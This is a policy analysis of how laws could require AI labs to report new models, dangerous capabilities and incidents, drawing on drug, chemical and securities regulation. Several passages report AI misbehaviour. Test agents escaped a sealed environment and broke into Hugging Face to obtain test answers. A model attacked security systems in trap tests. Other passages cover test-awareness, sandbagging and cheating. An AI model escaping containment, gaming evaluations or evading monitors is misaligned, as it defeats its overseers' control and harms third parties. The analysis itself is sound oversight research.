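Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed the rule closest to the FDA's waiting period. Under his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This speed limit, one of five elements he sets out for legislation, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

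Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The wait covers only that use, so staff could presumably still use the models for other work in the meantime. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter commentary, contrasts the 14 days with the much longer period that Amodei wants in law, and adds that Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

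A waiting period lets regulators act only if they receive information during it. The FDA's 30 days matter because reviewers have the toxicology results and can impose a hold. If Congress enacted a 60-day wait without a filing, the lab would have two more months to test its model, which has some value, but officials would learn nothing in that time. Combining the wait with Delaney and colleagues' 14-day report would leave regulators 46 days to read it and object, or 76 days under a 90-day wait. Under Anthropic's present 14-day wait, the report would be due just as the wait ended.

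The law would also have to define a "much stronger" model. The IND rule applies to any new drug, whether or not it is unusually strong. Amodei's trigger combines an event that can be dated, the start of work on the next model, with a judgment about ability that the lab would probably be the first to make. A drafter could instead require every new frontier model to wait unless its developer showed that it was only slightly better than the last.

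### Delay, secrecy and the word "testing"

Companies will object first to the delay. If every saved copy of a model needed its own 30-day wait, a lab that updated its internal model weekly would always be using one at least four versions old. Filing one report and amending it when access widens would remove most of that delay, much as a drug company can raise a dose without restarting the 30-day wait.

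A longer wait for work on the next model would still be a significant burden. Amodei called the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next model "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and 60 days is longer than that. The wait would also bind only developers within reach of the law. Amodei proposes pairing the rules with export controls on China and safety negotiations, so the case for a long wait depends partly on whether those work. David Sacks, according to Axios, has called the plan regulatory capture. A leading company may well gain from rules it helped to design, although a wait tied to the strongest models would presumably fall most heavily on the companies that build them.

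Keeping filings confidential is a more serious problem. Rivals could learn from a filing that a lab had a new model long before launch, and attackers could learn how the lab monitors its staff. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one lab's shift toward internal research could push its competitors to speed up. They recommend a general public summary, with the details going to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Drug law offers a precedent, because the FDA will not normally disclose even that an IND exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. An agency holding such filings on every frontier lab would become a target for spies and would need security to match.

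The most awkward objection to requiring a report before first use is that nobody can separate testing from use. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos available to staff on February 24, and ran a 24-hour check for misaligned behavior before deploying the model widely inside the company. Lawyers could argue over which of these steps began its use. The IND rule avoids this argument because it covers trials even though they are tests. An AI rule could do the same by basing the duty to report on the access a model gets, whatever the purpose. Labs would have to file a report for an evaluation on their live code but not for one in a sealed environment. They would then have a reason to build better sealed environments, which seems a useful side effect.

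Quarterly summaries can arrive late, but they are easier to enforce than reports triggered by significant change. Officials can see at once that a summary is missing, whereas they have to trust the company to notice a significant change. Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent triggers might also tempt companies to rush their reports. Keeping both, with the quarterly date as a fallback, adds little work because the routine report can mostly repeat the previous one.

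### Scoring first use

| Test | First human dose | First access of a model to company systems | Quarterly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can drafters define the event? | Yes | Yes, if the law names the kind of access | Yes, it is a date |
| Can the company tell when it happens? | Yes | Mostly, from access records | Yes |
| Does the report come in time? | Yes, 30 days ahead | Yes if the filing comes first, less so within 14 days afterwards | Up to three months late |
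| Is it hard to avoid? | Fairly, though a company can hold its first trial abroad | Less so, since access can grow in small steps | Yes, but a company can say little |
| Are useless reports few? | Fairly | Yes if later copies need only amendments | No, many will repeat the last |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes, through doctors, volunteers and ethics committees | Only with access to the lab's records | The date, but not the contents |

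The largest difference, in the last row, is who knows about the first use. Several people outside the sponsor, including the volunteers, know about a human trial, while almost everyone who knows when a model first gained access to a lab's code works for the lab. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their published frameworks leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since the summaries are confidential and few people can compare them with the frameworks.

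Outside evaluators with access to the lab would help more. Charnock and colleagues cite two examples. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed internal risk across the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. These evaluators could read the logs that record when a new model first changed the company's code.

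## Reporting what tests show: dangerous-capability evaluations

A lab's logs can show when a model first had access to company code, but they reveal little about whether the model could break into a power company. Only tests can show that, so a legislature might require a lab to tell an agency when it finds a dangerous ability. American rules on virus research and industrial chemicals already impose duties based on findings. In both fields, officials have accused people of withholding a troubling result, and the accused have replied that the rule did not cover the result.

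### Enhanced viruses and a withheld blood test

The select agent rules cover known pathogens, while separate policies cover experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy for federally funded research. Its stricter category covered work on potential pandemic pathogens if a researcher could reasonably expect the work to make the pathogen spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity. The researcher first judged whether the work fell into this category, a committee at the institution reviewed that judgment, and the funding department had to approve the work. Researchers also had to keep reassessing as results came in, since an experiment can produce a more dangerous virus than expected.

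President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect. The order told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked grant holders to search their own projects for work the order covered, so the system still relied on researchers to identify such work themselves.

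One earlier NIH grant had a condition closer to a capability threshold. NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for experiments with engineered bat coronaviruses. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop and tell NIH. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice given one such virus had become sicker than mice given the parent, and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away. EcoHealth answered that it had put the data in its 2018 annual report. It also argued that the laboratory had counted copies of the viral genome, which is not the same as measuring how well live virus grows. The grant condition did not specify how to measure growth.

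Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is vaguer about what triggers a report and applies much more widely. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The information need not prove harm. EPA guidance generally gives companies 30 days to report.

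DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting chemical, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, after its supplier 3M had found eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, DuPont tested the blood of female workers and learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant woman to her fetus. EPA got this result twenty years later from a lawyer who was suing the company. When the agency brought a case in 2004, DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting requirement differently. It settled in December 2005, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects. EPA called the penalty its largest ever of that kind, but the whole settlement was less than one day of DuPont's sales.

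DuPont had a result to withhold only because it had tested its workers' blood. Section 8(e) does not require companies to run any tests, and EPA must use other powers to order studies. In 1991, the agency offered capped penalties to firms that came forward, and it received more than 10,000 overdue studies from their files.

### When a lab crosses its own threshold

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities, set a capability threshold for each, and list the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies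 if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply this definition to an unreleased model called Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level, and told the public the next day. Its previous models had reached only High. Staff had to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. The company restricted the model's network and tool access, added protection for the weights, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning during training, evaluation and ordinary use.

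The company confirmed the rating on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which experts set the model against a hardened web browser. The model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had by then delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had also held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions, and restarted the main one on August 28 under stricter rules. By launch, OpenAI required a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended, before anyone could use it internally.

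The words "cannot rule out" set a low standard of knowledge. If the framework had required a finding that the model *was* Critical, the controls might not have taken effect until about September 1, twenty-six days later. The weakness is that one company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough.

### Who has to be told

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline that begins when a lab finds that a model has crossed the lab's own threshold. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for failing to follow a published framework, so a company that promised in its framework to notify an agency would presumably have to do so. That gives cautious companies a reason to leave the promise out. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said the company would notify a US government body if a model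 needed stronger protections than the company's standard at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission when its model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, so formally the duty also covers a developer that achieves such capabilities with a small training run. In practice, nobody has a precise test for matching the most advanced models, and the article that sets this duty doesn't require a second notice when a model the developer has already reported gets better at hacking.

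President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to give the Commerce Department the results of their safety tests. While the order was still in force, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) found that system limited and proposed a fuller one in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In their scheme, "finders", such as developers and independent researchers, send evidence of a dangerous ability to a "coordinator" inside the government, who sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them.

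One of their worked examples is a hacking ability that testers discover before a model's release. The developer and the government then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have anything comparable. This is the best argument for a duty to report findings, because recipients who know about a specific ability can work out what to defend. A water utility, for example, couldn't tell what to patch from a notice that a lab had started a training run.

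Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to report too little if they fear that the law won't protect a report. The scheme also assumes good tests, since the paper sets aside how to evaluate models.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026, covers reports on capabilities as well as incidents. Using one channel for both would spare companies a second set of contacts, and an accident sometimes reveals an ability that nobody had tested for. But a deadline designed for accidents would need to be adapted for capabilities. An intrusion happens at a recorded time, while an evaluation may run for three weeks as the evidence grows from one surprising success to a settled result. Drafters would have to choose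 when in that process the deadline starts to run, and the earliest point that a company has used publicly is OpenAI's "cannot rule out".

### Time horizons and a hardened network

METR measures how capable models are by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers collect tasks, record how long skilled people took to complete them, and let each model try. A model might succeed on nearly all the ten-minute tasks, most of the two-hour ones and very few that take a person a week. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

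The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If H is today's horizon, the horizon after t months is

H × 2^(t/3.6)

That is a tenfold increase in a year, and a factor of 1.8 between one quarterly report and the next.

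Most of the tasks involve software, which may make the models look more capable than they are. METR also tested work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to the speed of change than to what a model would achieve on a messy real project.

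The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking more directly by building imitation company networks and having AI models attack them. The first, called The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer saved copy of the same model doubled the success rate.

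AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design, and left out the deliberately planted weakness that earlier networks contained. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds times and costs:

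| Model | Runs in which it took the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, but they faced no active defenders. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The result is still striking. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

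Results from another tester, Irregular, are less lopsided. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. A law that requires a report when a model compromises a hardened network unaided would have covered GPT-6 Astra, but one that requires a report when a model solves an Elite challenge would not have.

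### From out of reach to crossed

Suppose a lab with OpenAI's 2026 history reported its models' threshold levels to the agency at the end of each quarter. On June 30 it would truthfully have rated its strongest model High. On August 6 it could no longer rule out Critical for its next model, and on September 1 it confirmed that rating. The agency would have heard on September 30, 55 days after the first finding. OpenAI told the public within a day, but it did so voluntarily.

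Forecasters who follow the field closely have also underestimated AI capabilities. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, when the longest measured so far was about five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote on March 5 that this already felt much too low, because a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If an agency had set a threshold in January at a level it expected to matter in December, models could have passed it before summer.

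### Perplexity as a common measure

Some researchers at OpenAI would prefer a single general measure to a separate test for each danger. In November, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal as a call for limits across the industry.

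A model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Take four tokens in a row to which the model had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is that product raised to the power −1/4:

0.01^(−1/4) ≈ 3.2

The model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A lower number is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, here about 1.15, which is the prediction error that pretraining reduces.

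Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithms are natural), in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be and says labs may not be testing for them today. This is an argument for a general measure, because a hacking test cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing.

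On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, widened this into a proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The scheme resembles a permission rule, but the labs would run it by agreement among themselves.

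Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because labs measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning, tools and long working time add to a model's abilities. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Its perplexity figures recently broke from their trend while two broad indexes of ability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

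Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A lab could train on text that resembles the test or change how it divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that labs already divide text differently, with Anthropic's models using more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Two models could predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,040. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its error per token is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,600, its error per token is 0.65, and it appears to have passed the whole of Pachocki's window. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion.

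The last objection is that a cap on perplexity would push labs toward reinforcement learning, where they could keep improving a model without changing its measured perplexity.

These objections are serious for a limit that stops work, because a company with a great deal of money at stake will look for a way around it. They matter less if perplexity only triggers a notice. Perplexity can be measured during pretraining, before any hacking test makes sense, and it doesn't depend on how cleverly a tester prompts the model. An agency could keep its own secret text and have an inspector run the model on it. Such a notice would complement a count of training operations, because it would also cover a lab that reached the same quality with fewer operations, though it would not identify any particular danger.

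### Why a low score proves little

Elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out an ability, affects the results of every capability test. Testers can miss an ability by making too few attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A model that succeeds on average once in twenty tries has a 77 percent chance of failing five times in a row, but an attacker who makes a hundred tries will almost certainly succeed at least once. A rule that requires reporting "what tests show" should therefore specify a minimum number of attempts, the tools that testers must supply, and a budget.

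A test can also be too easy. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the training data. It replaced the test with twenty more recently published flaws, and during that test the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can't show whether the next model is better. New tests cost more each time, since people have to do the tasks first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

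Models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI built traps that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56 percent of the tests modeled on the original exercise, and Astra never did. Better training could explain the difference, and OpenAI has other evidence for that explanation, but a model that had spotted the trap would also have scored zero. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing evaluations. In capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model fails on purpose. METR looked for this before GPT-5's release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review caught many cases of cheating.

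Even tests run honestly have wide error bars. The 12-hour horizon that surprised Cotra had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or about thirteen months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the newer data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves were less certain, because every one could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow.

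A drafter can allow for this by putting the reporting line well below the danger line. Suppose officials are worried about models with a 100-hour horizon and labs test every three months. Horizons may grow by 1.8 times between tests and the measurement may be 2.3 times too low, so the report should be due at

100 ÷ (1.8 × 2.3) ≈ 24 hours

The best public models have already passed that threshold. With monthly tests, it could rise to about 36 hours. These early reports will sometimes prove unnecessary, which is tolerable if they only give notice but much harder to defend if they require work to stop.

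### Thresholds that move and tests that nobody runs

A company that sets its own threshold can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There were arguments for both changes, but a legal duty that depended on crossing OpenAI's thresholds would have changed with them, without a legislative vote. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, which lets outsiders object after the fact. A statute could also fix the thresholds for reporting and let companies choose different ones for managing their own work.

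Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the incentive not to test as a reason for regulating companies by their spending. That incentive can affect honest companies too. Suppose a lab sees a one-in-five chance that its new model is over a threshold, and detecting this would delay launch by 30 days. A thorough evaluation would catch nine crossings in ten, and a quick one three in ten. The expected delay is 5.4 days with the thorough evaluation (0.2 × 0.9 × 30) and 1.8 days with the quick one. A manager under pressure can find respectable reasons to choose the quick one, such as its lower price or the engineers' time it saves.

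A law can remove most of that advantage by treating a model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise. A "cannot rule out" standard works this way if lawmakers apply it strictly, since a lab that has not tested for a capability cannot rule it out. The FDA relies on the same idea when it halts a trial because it has too little information to judge the risk. Protection for labs that report early, like EPA's capped penalties, may also help, at least with results labs already have on file.

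### Fixed test dates and outside testers

Mandatory test dates are meant for labs that would rather not test. Anthropic once planned a full assessment whenever a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. At the growth rate METR currently reports, the time horizon can triple in six months. A lawmaker would probably want tests at set points during training, before a model first gets access to company systems, and every month or quarter once it is in use.

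Few people can run those tests. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay its results for some time after a release or lead it to skip a model. AISI, which has government funding, had a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, but it published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch. Government-funded testers would need enough staff to meet the legal deadlines and a duty to pass urgent findings to the agency before writing them up.

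Limited access restricts what outsiders can conclude. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or the safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If low capability is what keeps the risk low, officials most need to hear about capability gains, which a lab's own risk report may miss.

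The next month METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but not from an agency that can keep them confidential. A statute could require outside testers to send their unredacted reports to the agency on the day the company receives them, so that officials do not depend on what the company agrees to publish.

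## Reporting a material event or incident

Evaluators mostly find the abilities they think to look for. Others come to light through incidents such as an unplanned break-in. For decades, American securities law has required companies to report important events within days. It relies on an open-ended test called "materiality", under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Drafters of AI rules could borrow this test.

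### Form 8-K and the four-day clock

A company with shares listed in the United States must file a current report, Form 8-K, after certain events, in addition to its regular reports. Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Business Beats Basics* (2024) lists common ones, including signing or ending a major contract, filing for bankruptcy, changing auditors, correcting flawed accounts and losing a top executive. The company may voluntarily report other events under Item 8.01. The usual deadline is four business days, so if a chief executive resigns on a Thursday, the filing is due the following Wednesday.

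For most items, the deadline is counted from the event. Under Item 1.05, on cyberattacks, the SEC (2023) instead requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday, March 2, investigates, and decides on Friday, March 20, that it is material. The filing is due on Thursday, March 26, which is 24 days after the discovery.

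A company could delay its reporting deadline by delaying its decision on whether an incident is material, so the SEC requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". The agency's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee postponing its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company extending its own deadlines for assessing an incident while one is under way. The SEC also considers it unreasonable to wait for complete information when the company already knows that intruders have reached its most valuable systems.

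Some commenters wanted a numerical threshold instead, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can matter a great deal without crossing such a threshold, for example when thieves steal sensitive customer data. It allowed companies to delay disclosure when the Attorney General finds that disclosing would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, with an extension of another 30 and, in extraordinary cases, a final 60.

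The SEC added the item because general standards had worked poorly. Its staff had told companies in 2011 that existing rules could require them to disclose cyber incidents, and the commission repeated the advice in 2018. Companies still disclosed too little, usually in annual reports, and the level of detail varied widely. The duty became much easier to enforce once it had its own item and deadline.

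The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, doubted the item's usefulness, according to Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025), which described a revision as likely. Trade associations have asked the agency to rescind the item or limit it to incidents that cause "actual harm", according to LexBlog. The SEC's 2026 proposals so far would not change it. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) lists none that would do so as of September 1, though broader disclosure amendments were still to come. The November proposal described in WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) concerns executive pay. Another proposal, from May, would let companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. If the SEC adopts it, Form 8-K will matter more, because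 investors could otherwise wait six months for news.

### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had left out when it asked shareholders to approve a sale of its assets. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be quite likely to think it important, that is, if it would probably have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. The Court did not want the standard set too low, warning that an "avalanche" of trivial disclosure would not help investors, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026).

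The materiality test is hard to apply to an event that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them. Shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The company argued that talks became material only once the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected this bright-line rule and told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its expected size, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

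Suppose a listed company worth $400 billion learns that its unreleased model is very good at attacking industrial control systems. Its staff estimate a 2 percent chance that someone steals the model and uses it in an attack. Such an attack would cost the public $50 billion, and the company expects courts to make it pay a tenth of that.

- Expected harm to the public: 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion
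- Expected cost to the company: 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million, or 0.025 percent of its value

An investor in a $400 billion company could reasonably ignore an expected cost of $100 million from a dangerous model, which is 0.025 percent of the company's value. If the same company had a 25 percent chance of winning a contract worth $40 billion to it, the expected gain would be $10 billion, or 2.5 percent of its value, and investors would very likely want to know. For a company worth $10 billion, the expected cost of the same dangerous model would be 1 percent of its value, which is much closer to material, although the danger to the public is $1 billion in both cases.

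The courts have set no percentage threshold for materiality, and the SEC tells companies to consider damage to reputation and likely action by regulators as well, which can narrow the gap. After the government's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a listed lab would have good reason to tell investors about a model's ability if it was likely to provoke a similar order. But the report would then depend on how the lab expected officials to react, even though officials are the people who need the information.

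Form 8-K also does not cover some labs. Alphabet (the owner of Google DeepMind), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are listed in the United States and must file. SEC staff guidance applies the triggering events to subsidiaries too, so an event inside DeepMind can require Alphabet to file. Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, has an American listing but files a different form for foreign companies, mostly to pass on what it has published elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic built their frontier models as private companies, with no duty to file current reports. According to press reports in late 2025, both were preparing for possible listings, which would bring them under the rule.

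An open standard nonetheless has an advantage for AI. Nobody drafting a list of reportable events in 2020 would have included a model that breaks out of a test to steal the answers, but "an event that a reasonable official would think important" covers it without amendment. The drawback is that the company is the first to judge what is important.

### AI incident rules side by side

Legislators writing AI incident rules have mostly chosen to list reportable events. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and suggests starting with the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. The main rules differ largely in how many hazards they cover.

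| Rule | What a developer must report | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if someone dies or is hurt; catastrophic harm; certain deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
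| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not law | As in California, but with no injury needed for stolen weights or loss of control | 72 hours from "reasonable belief"; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Commerce Department; police for imminent danger |
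| AI Incident Reporting Act, not law | Attempts to evade control, threats to weights, dangerous abilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Department |

California and New York count deception as a reportable incident only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definitions.

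*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from the 15 days in an earlier draft. In the July text on Representative Trahan's website, the 72-hour clock starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour clock starts when it "discovers" one that threatens life. A company that strongly suspected a threat to life could argue that it had not yet discovered one and still had three days. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer would have to decide what it means in the first hours of an emergency.

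### Hugging Face, July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with its usual safety filters off, in an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

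Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, went through each part of the state definition. The three categories that require harm did not apply, which left deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but they may also have simply used every means available, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test exclusion probably did not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and cost little.

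Their conclusion that reporting was arguably not mandatory seems right, although the last point is debatable. An AI system that finds an unknown flaw, escapes and attacks a stranger has demonstrated several of the steps a catastrophic attack would need, so a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report. But that is a weak basis for a legal duty. Arnold and Llerena object more fundamentally that deciding whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. Even a mandatory report would have needed little beyond the date and a short summary. It could have omitted how strong the sealed environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

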